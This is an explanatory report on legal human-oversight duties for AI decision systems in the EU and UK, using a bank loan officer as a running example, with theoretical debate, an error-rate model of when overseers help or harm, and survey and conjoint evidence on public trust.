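# Human oversight requirements for AI: whether they build trust and safety, and how overseers are trained

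## What the law requires of human overseers, and what trust means here

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Laws increasingly require it where an AI system makes or informs decisions about people, such as those about credit, jobs or welfare benefits. Legislators hope that oversight will make AI systems safer and make people more willing to accept them. Evidence that it does one is not necessarily evidence that it does the other.

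For example, a bank might use an AI system to score applications for personal loans and recommend approval or refusal. A loan officer must accept or reject each recommendation before the applicant gets an answer. Under European law, the company that developed the system and placed it on the market is the provider, and the bank, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The loan officer is the overseer, the person assigned to monitor the system and to accept, change or stop its outputs. Because she decides before anything takes effect, the bank has a human in the loop. An oversight duty is a legal requirement that an AI system or an automated decision be subject to human oversight.

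The loan officer can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information shows that it is wrong, as when she accepts the system's refusal of a loan although the payslips in front of her contradict it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, as when she rejects sound recommendations because a machine produced them.

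Researchers describe an overseer's performance by her override rate, the share of the system's outputs that she changes or rejects; her detection rate, the share of its wrong outputs that she catches; and her false override rate, the share of its right outputs that she rejects. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects 80, of which 60 were wrong, has an override rate of 8%, a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of about 2% (20 out of 900). A colleague who rejects 80 at random has the same override rate, but on average she catches only 8 of the 100 errors and rejects 72 correct recommendations. The bank can calculate the override rate from its own records. To calculate the other two, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

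### Trust and trustworthiness

The applicant, the loan officer and the bank's board may all say that they trust the system but mean different things. The applicant's trust is an example of public trust, which is the willingness of citizens and affected people to accept an AI system's use and its decisions. The loan officer's trust shows in her reliance, meaning how far she follows the system's output. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows right outputs and does not follow wrong ones, so she fails if she accepts every output or none. The board's trust is its willingness to adopt the system, meaning to buy it and put it to use.

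The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, lists among the Act's aims "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". This is trust in the sense of adoption, but Article 14 of the Act treats an overseer's excessive reliance on AI as a hazard. A finding that "trust rose" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose trust the researchers measured.

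Trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people around it. It depends on whether the decisions are sound and whether somebody catches the ones that are not. Trust can rise while trustworthiness stays the same. Suppose the bank first runs its system with no reviewer, then appoints the loan officer and tells applicants that a person checks every decision. If she accepts every recommendation, each applicant gets the same answer the machine alone would have given. Applicants may still feel safer, because they know there is a reviewer but have no way of knowing her detection rate.

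The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns of this effect in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says deployers and affected people may wrongly assume that human operators will always notice and deal with any anomaly, and so expect too much of the system. The warning is based on reasoning and past failures rather than measurements of anyone's confidence, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs or how large it is. The EDPS calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, a standard the silent reviewer in the example plainly doesn't meet.

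### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the older of the EU's two main rules. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

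As an exception, an organisation may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human then intervenes after the decision and on request, unlike a loan officer who reviews every file in advance.

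Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if the loan officer takes the decision. This gives the bank a reason to employ her whether or not she ever changes an outcome. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public that processing is automated where "it is carried out without human intervention". Read literally, that would let a single click take a decision outside the rule, but courts and regulators have generally wanted more human involvement than that. There is still a temptation to practise minimal compliance, which means meeting the wording of an oversight duty while giving the overseer little real influence on outcomes.

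The closest parallel outside the EU is in the United Kingdom, which inherited the GDPR. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 there. Under the new text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. UK law therefore explicitly addresses the reviewer who only clicks, whereas in the EU, whether such a review counts depends on how courts and regulators read "solely". But UK courts and regulators must still work out what "meaningful" means.

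Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the rewrite, argued in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that it could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. EDRi welcomed the rewrite's deletion from an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. But a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) again contained a recital on the contract exception and on decisions that a human could also take. Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The 2016 wording stands until the two institutions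 agree on a text.

### What the AI Act demands of providers and deployers

Article 22 determines when a person must be available, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what that person must be able to do. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that list covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness falls under essential services, so the list covers the bank's system.

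Article 14 puts the design duty on the provider. The company must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

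- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, above all where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
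- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

For the loan officer, this might mean documentation that warns her about poor performance on self-employed applicants, and a screen that shows which facts most affected the score. Some of these abilities are easier to verify than others. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and a person who is aware of the bias may still fail to resist it. Article 14 also doesn't set a target detection rate or a minimum time per case. A provider complies by making good oversight possible, which is as much as a software company can do from outside the bank.

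The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks need to be separate because the second adds little if both people make the same mistakes. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second checker tends to miss whatever the first one missed, the figure is much closer to 40%. Under a broad exception, the two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these fields have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems.

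Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Its second paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The loan officer needs competence and training to recognise a bad recommendation, and authority to reject it. Support presumably includes time and the backing of her managers, though the article does not define it. The bank must also follow the provider's instructions for use, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A financial institution that follows the governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the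 general duty to monitor the system's operation, but it must still assign suitable overseers.

Article 26 otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The division of labour between provider and deployer looks fragile here, because oversight can fail even when one of them does its part well. A bank might allow its loan officer only forty seconds per file despite the provider's excellent interface, or train her well but give her a score that nobody can interpret.

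### AI literacy before and after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, binds providers and deployers of AI systems in general, not only those covered by the high-risk rules. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters, for example, is covered.

As first enacted, Article 4 required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", under which organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU explained that a stringent duty did not suit every type of organisation and especially burdened smaller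 enterprises. The Commission and the member states must now help organisations, partly through published examples of how to comply.

The old duty was aimed at a result, although "to their best extent" had already softened it, while the new one concerns effort. An authority could once have asked whether the loan officer knew enough, but now it can ask whether the bank did something to help her learn. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that organisations need no standardised training, external certificate or AI officer. It does recommend that they document their measures, and it cautions that a lack of literacy can amount to a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. Such documentation can show that a course took place, but it is weaker evidence that anyone left the course better at catching errors.

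The stricter wording applied from 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, however, enforcement of the literacy rules began only on 2 August 2026, six days after the softer wording took effect. For overseers of high-risk systems, the change matters less than it might seem because Article 26(2) separately requires "necessary" competence and training, though that requirement does not apply yet.

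### Duties that do not yet apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were running late, and the Omnibus moved the date.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision, here the bank | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
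| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

No study can therefore have measured the effects of Article 14 in force yet, so any evidence on it is indirect. Researchers have asked people how they feel about imagined decisions with and without a human reviewer, had volunteers supervise AI advice in laboratories, and observed oversight in organisations that adopted it voluntarily or under other laws. Courts and investigators have also examined some oversight arrangements that failed. This evidence is relevant, but volunteers in an experiment have no manager and no queue of waiting applicants, and employers who chose oversight may take it more seriously than those who were required to adopt it.

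Under the transitional rules of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, high-risk systems already on the market or in service by the December 2027 start date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installs its loan system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without being subject to Article 14. Researchers might use such systems as a comparison group, but firms that hurry to launch before a deadline probably differ from firms that wait.

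## Theory: why an oversight duty might work, and why it might not

The debate about oversight duties still rests largely on argument. Defenders expect an overseer to catch errors the machine misses, answer for the decision and treat the affected person with dignity. Critics say that people are bad at catching a machine's errors and that the duty makes poor systems look acceptable. The two sides may be right about different systems, and a simple model of error rates helps to show which side is right about a given system.

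### The case for the duty

An AI system applies general patterns to individual people and cannot account for facts it was not given. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it.

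They also describe Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MiDAS system accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was lower but still 44%. This comparison favours human review, but it was not an experiment, and the agency may have sent its reviewers different kinds of cases.

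The argument about responsibility starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that such a system can neither compensate a victim nor fear punishment. If a doctor must confirm an AI system's diagnosis, a patient who receives the wrong treatment can hold the doctor accountable. But the patient could sue the hospital whether or not a doctor had checked the diagnosis, so the doctor mainly adds a person who has to give reasons.

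Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the dignity argument. On the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to data, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On the weak version, the human matters because she does something for the affected person, such as listening to their side or explaining the outcome. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it does nothing like this for applicants. Corrêa and colleagues give an example that fits the weak version, in which a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks may learn that he is caring for his siblings, and extend his deadlines.

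Lawmakers rarely say which of these jobs they want the human to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, illustrated here with the loan officer.

| Role | What the human is there to do | How a loan officer might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for circumstances, counter bias | Approves an applicant whose income the system misread |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Assesses files by hand when the system fails |
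| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of affected people | Hears the applicant in person |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Signs the decision and answers for it |
| Stand-in | Prove that somebody has acted, or represent human values | Lets the bank show a regulator that it has a reviewer |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds each refusal for a day |
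| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeps her post after the bank automates scoring |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Helps applicants to use the system |

An officer can succeed in one role and fail in another. She can slow decisions down or keep her job without catching a single error, so a duty that adds friction may do nothing for accuracy. Crootof and colleagues also warn lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a person added to a machine brings only her strengths. The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The pair may instead combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the whole arrangement, including the interface and the organisation around it.

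### Building distrust into institutions

The EU also hopes that oversight will lead people to trust AI and adopt it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues that AI can still earn this trust if the people who design institutions expect overseers to fail.

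Laux takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who saw a paradox in democracy. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all assume that people in office may be incompetent or corrupt. Citizens can take the risk of trusting officials because they have a remedy if their trust proves misplaced. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight:

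- justification, which includes evidence that overseers are competent;
- periodical mandates, such as rotating auditors so that they do not grow too close to the companies they audit;
- collective decisions, since several people are harder to corrupt than one;
- limits on the powers of each oversight body;
- accountability through courts and appeals;
- transparency.

These principles can conflict. Laux notes that rotation may remove auditors just as they become good at the job. He also doubts that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches would make overseers more competent as a group, because two people are almost always too few for their individual mistakes to cancel out. He suggests adding a third person if the aim is to improve group competence.

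Laux explains how trust in oversight could be justified, but does not show that people would trust it. An applicant who has never heard of the bank's auditors has no reason to feel reassured by their rotation. Laux also wrote mainly about public institutions, where citizens can already rely on elections and courts.

### Green's case against

The most influential objections come from Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

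Green argues that people cannot do what these documents ask of them. An agency can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly, and Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. As for "meaningful" input, most of the research he reviewed suggests that neither the power to override nor an explanation of the output improves decisions, and that automation bias persists after training. This evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and mostly concerns predictive tools such as risk scores, not the language models that many organisations now use.

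He also gives a reason to expect failure, taken from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the original prediction. But an overseer only needs to recognise some of the system's failures, not predict better than it does on average. She may manage this if she has information that the system lacks, such as a letter from the applicant's new employer. If she has only the same information as the system, it is much less clear how she would recognise its failures.

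Green's other main objection is that the duty legitimises systems that agencies should not be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in showing it to judges if it may not change any.

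Better overseers would not fully answer this objection. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and an excellent overseer would make the system harder to oppose by reducing false matches.

### Institutional oversight and the replies to it

Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", moves the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the system. Green does not propose removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use. The report would first have to show that the use crosses no "red line", which rules out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm became.

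It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should decide. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most or all of the decision. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may involve the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

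If the agency wants staff to oversee the algorithm, it must also produce evidence that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, and continued monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. He bases this partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

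Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Such cases show that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. But Green's proposal rests only on the claim that an agency should not assume its staff can do so, and the reply does not refute that claim.

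Laux favours written justifications and tests, but raises the possibly harder problem of finding a benchmark to test against. Investigators can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a report full of figures could create an illusion of certainty.

A third reply is that Green defines oversight too narrowly, as human judgment when an algorithm produces a specific output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight. It adds systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many decisions and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight, in which people enforce legal and contractual obligations. An analyst who notices that a credit model has started to refuse far more self-employed applicants is doing systemic oversight, without having to judge any single file. Part of the disagreement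 with Green is therefore about how to define oversight. But the two added kinds monitor a system that somebody has already chosen to use, so they do not replace the public approval he demands beforehand.

Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. Green designed it for government, so a private bank, for example, has no council to approve its loan system. Elected bodies can approve bad systems, and volunteers in a short experiment may be more alert than staff who have done the job for years. Green's demand for evidence about the overseers seems the strongest part of his proposal, but Laux thought it would go too far to read such a requirement into the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act.

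### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues also offer the definition that they found missing. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it.
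- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses a self-employed applicant. An officer without causal power notices the mistake and clicks "approve", but the software doesn't register her decision. An officer without epistemic access can overturn the refusal but sees only a score, so she cannot tell that anything is wrong. An officer without self-control is so exhausted by the end of the day that she clicks through the file without paying attention. An officer without fitting intentions sees the mistake and leaves it, perhaps because the bank pays her by the file. The refusal stands in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Training the officer, for example, would not fix software that doesn't register her decision.

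Article 14 of the AI Act covers these conditions unevenly. The abilities to override an output and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, while the requirements on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about intentions. They also note that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. A loan officer, for example, can hardly spot an error caused by an outdated income figure if she cannot see the figure.

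Some measures help with one condition and harm another. An officer who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report after every override, she may let errors pass to avoid the paperwork. Employers can influence intentions to some extent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

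The definition requires an overseer to have "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open how much is sufficient in a given setting. Without a number, a bank could say that almost any officer qualifies.

### Blame without control

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By this standard, an overseer who could not have prevented a harm does not deserve blame for it, but people may still blame her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary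 by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The captain had authority over the ship but lacked epistemic access, because he did not know that switching an error-prone navigation system to manual mode had removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control unknowingly. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

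Green reports a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but their superiors had chosen the system.

People in this position may sense how little control they have. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one.

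All this weakens the argument that the duty makes somebody accountable. A named overseer gives the victim a person to blame, but punishing her deters nothing if she could not have acted differently, and it may reduce the pressure on the managers who bought the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how the oversight arrangement works, so that she is not made a scapegoat.

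### When oversight adds more errors than it removes

Corrêa and colleagues list over-reliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge among the objections to oversight, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. That conclusion would follow if overseers could do no harm, but they can reject correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, shows when such errors make oversight do more harm than good.

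Take decisions with only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong output makes it right and rejecting a right one makes it wrong. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *h* the overseer's detection rate and *f* her false override rate. The error rate after oversight is the errors she misses plus the errors she creates:

*e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Oversight lowers the error rate below *e* only if *h·e* is greater than *f*·(1 − *e*). Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The loan officer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. She corrects 30 errors but introduces 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 58. She would break even if she wrongly overrode about 3.2% of the correct decisions. The table shows the same officer with better and worse systems.

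| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after oversight | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 | 15% |

The officer is equally skilled in every row, but she more than quadruples the best system's errors and nearly halves the worst system's. When a system is wrong more than half the time, as MiDAS was, even a reviewer who rejected outputs at random would reduce the errors. This is a problem for defenders of the duty, because oversight corrects the most errors in systems so poor that Green would have the agency withdraw them, and it easily does harm when the system is accurate.

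The two rates are also linked. Crootof and colleagues note that, for classifiers in general, catching more true cases usually means raising more false alarms. The officer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks and rejects those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both her detection rate and her false override rate. In the textbook model, the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for errors. Under that assumption, the officer in the example could raise her threshold until she wrongly rejected only 1% of correct outputs. She would then catch about 37% of the errors instead of 60%, but the total would fall from 50 to about 41.

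Pressure to override more often can therefore backfire. Green found official guidance warning that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. An officer who responds by lowering her threshold for overriding may satisfy the guidance but make more mistakes. She can do little to improve on a very accurate system. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, her best possible threshold would only cut errors from ten to about nine and a half per 1,000 cases.

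A bank can make the same officer's review more effective by choosing which cases she sees, one of the measures that Sterz and colleagues suggest. If a filter picks out 100 doubtful cases containing 30 of the 50 errors, then at her original rates she corrects 18 errors and spoils about three correct outputs. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 35. This estimate is optimistic because doubtful cases are probably harder to judge, but it shows that reviewing a well-chosen subset may work better than reviewing every case.

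Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If correcting an error does an amount of good *A* and spoiling a right output does an amount of harm *B*, oversight is beneficial when *h·e·A* is greater than *f*·(1 − *e*)·*B*. In the main example, *A* would have to be about 1.3 times *B*. Suppose the 1,000 cases are accusations of benefit fraud, and 50 of the accused are innocent. The reviewer clears 30 innocent people and 38 guilty ones. If the agency considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud, her work is clearly worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

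In lending, people will disagree about these costs. A wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant, while a wrongful approval hurts the bank and perhaps a borrower who cannot repay. The bank and the applicant could therefore disagree about whether the same officer's record shows that she improves decisions. The calculation also leaves out her salary, the delay, and any value applicants place on having a person hear and explain their case.

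## Surveys and vignette experiments: whether people trust AI more when a human is involved

Researchers have measured how much people value human involvement by describing decisions to members of the public and asking how fair, legitimate or acceptable they seem. In most studies people prefer some human involvement, but often by a small margin. When researchers made them choose between human involvement and accuracy, accuracy mattered more. In a Chinese study of wrong decisions, people judged the decision more harshly when officials had taken part.

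### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short description of a decision and vary details at random. One group might read that a computer program refused a loan, and another that a loan officer also reviewed the program's refusal before it became final. Everyone then rates the decision, for example from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Because chance determines who reads which version, a clear difference between the average ratings must come from the detail that changed.

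In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options that differ in several features at once. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK how the government should process applications for visas and parking permits. This is one of their choice cards for work visas, slightly shortened:

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
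|---|---|---|
| Cost to government per application | £10 | £100 |
| Appeal | Possible | Possible |
| Who developed the algorithm | Home Office | University researchers |
| Share of the decision made by the algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm | 99% | 80% |
| Details of how the algorithm works | Available on request | Not public |

Respondents had to pick the process they would rather see in use. On this card, the algorithm makes the whole decision in both processes, so the choice can't show whether respondents prefer human involvement. On other cards, the algorithm made 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision, and an administrator made the rest.

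Each respondent saw five cards per task. The researchers compared how often respondents picked processes with, for example, a 75% human share than processes with no human share. The other features varied at random, so their effects average out. An effect of 4 percentage points could mean that respondents picked 52% of the processes with a feature and 48% of those without it.

### What a human is worth beside accuracy and a right to appeal

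Horvath and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019, in a sample that resembled the UK population. All of them judged processes for granting work visas and parking permits. For about half, the council granted parking permits by location, with little discretion. For the others, it granted them according to need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of discretion. The table shows by how many percentage points each change to a process raised or lowered the probability that respondents chose it.

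| Change in the process | Visas | Parking, by location | Parking, by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share rises from 0 to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from 0 to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
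| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Details of the algorithm become unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Of the nine estimates for the human share, only the 4-point effect for visas is statistically significant at the 5% level. Raising the algorithm's accuracy to 99% had an effect more than four times as large. Respondents rated perceived fairness separately. The effect of a 75% human share on those ratings was about half as large for visas and statistically indistinguishable from zero for parking.

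Losing the right to appeal mattered much more than losing the human share in the decision, so people may care more about a remedy for a bad decision than about human input into every decision. An appeal resembles the human intervention on request that Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees, but the cards did not specify who would hear the appeal.

Horvath and colleagues expected people to accept an inaccurate, opaque or expensive system more readily if a human was involved. They found little sign of this, except that people tolerated high costs more in one of the parking tasks. In their data, human involvement slightly raises acceptance of any system but does not make up for poor accuracy.

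The human share mattered more to respondents who preferred dealing with an administrator to using an app. They chose 47% of the visa processes with no human share and 54% of those with a 75% share. The share made little difference to respondents who liked apps. Knowledge of AI, measured by a short quiz, had no significant effect.

An overseer reviews what the system has already produced, so an administrator who makes 75% of a decision is not quite an overseer. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT was released, when fewer people had knowingly used an AI system.

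Two German conjoint studies by König and colleagues, reported in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, found a similar preference for performance. The first had about 600 participants and the second had 2,661. Respondents chose ten times between two algorithms for predicting burglaries, or no algorithm. In part of the second study, the algorithms predicted skin cancer instead. The algorithms differed in the share of burglaries or cancers they predicted, their transparency, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, and annual cost per household. Human oversight was not one of the features.

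In the first study, respondents valued transparency about as much as predicting 4.5 more of every 100 burglaries. In the second, they valued it about as much as a gain of roughly 4 percentage points when the algorithms predicted 5% to 15% of cases, and more than 6 points when the algorithms predicted 85% to 95%. König and colleagues conclude that people will trade transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

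The gains in accuracy that respondents required before giving up transparency may be substantial relative to the starting point. An algorithm that predicts 9.5% of burglaries instead of 5% predicts almost twice as many, and one that finds 91% of skin cancers instead of 85% misses 9 in 100 instead of 15. Still, respondents were willing to trade transparency for accuracy, and they preferred an opaque algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries to no algorithm at all.

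### What people say when nobody makes them choose

König and colleagues point out that people may value two features highly when asked about each one, yet clearly prefer one when they cannot have both. Ordinary opinion surveys are therefore hard to compare with conjoint experiments, because most survey questions don't require respondents to choose between features.

*What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence?* (2025) found that 57% of respondents insisted on a human newsreader, while 40% would not object to a machine-generated one. It also reports that the public recognises a role for machine learning in law but favours "keeping the final decision in human hands". *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports that only about 15% of people in a 2023 German survey favoured using AI in political decisions.

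These answers suggest that many people want a human to make the final decision, but they do not show how much accuracy, time or money people would give up for that. The British choice cards give a rough ranking of the assurances a government could offer. For visas, a 75% human share was worth 4 points, well below high accuracy (18) and a right to appeal (9), and close to having the Home Office rather than a private company develop the algorithm (5). For parking permits, not sharing personal data with other departments was worth 7 or 8 points, more than any human share.

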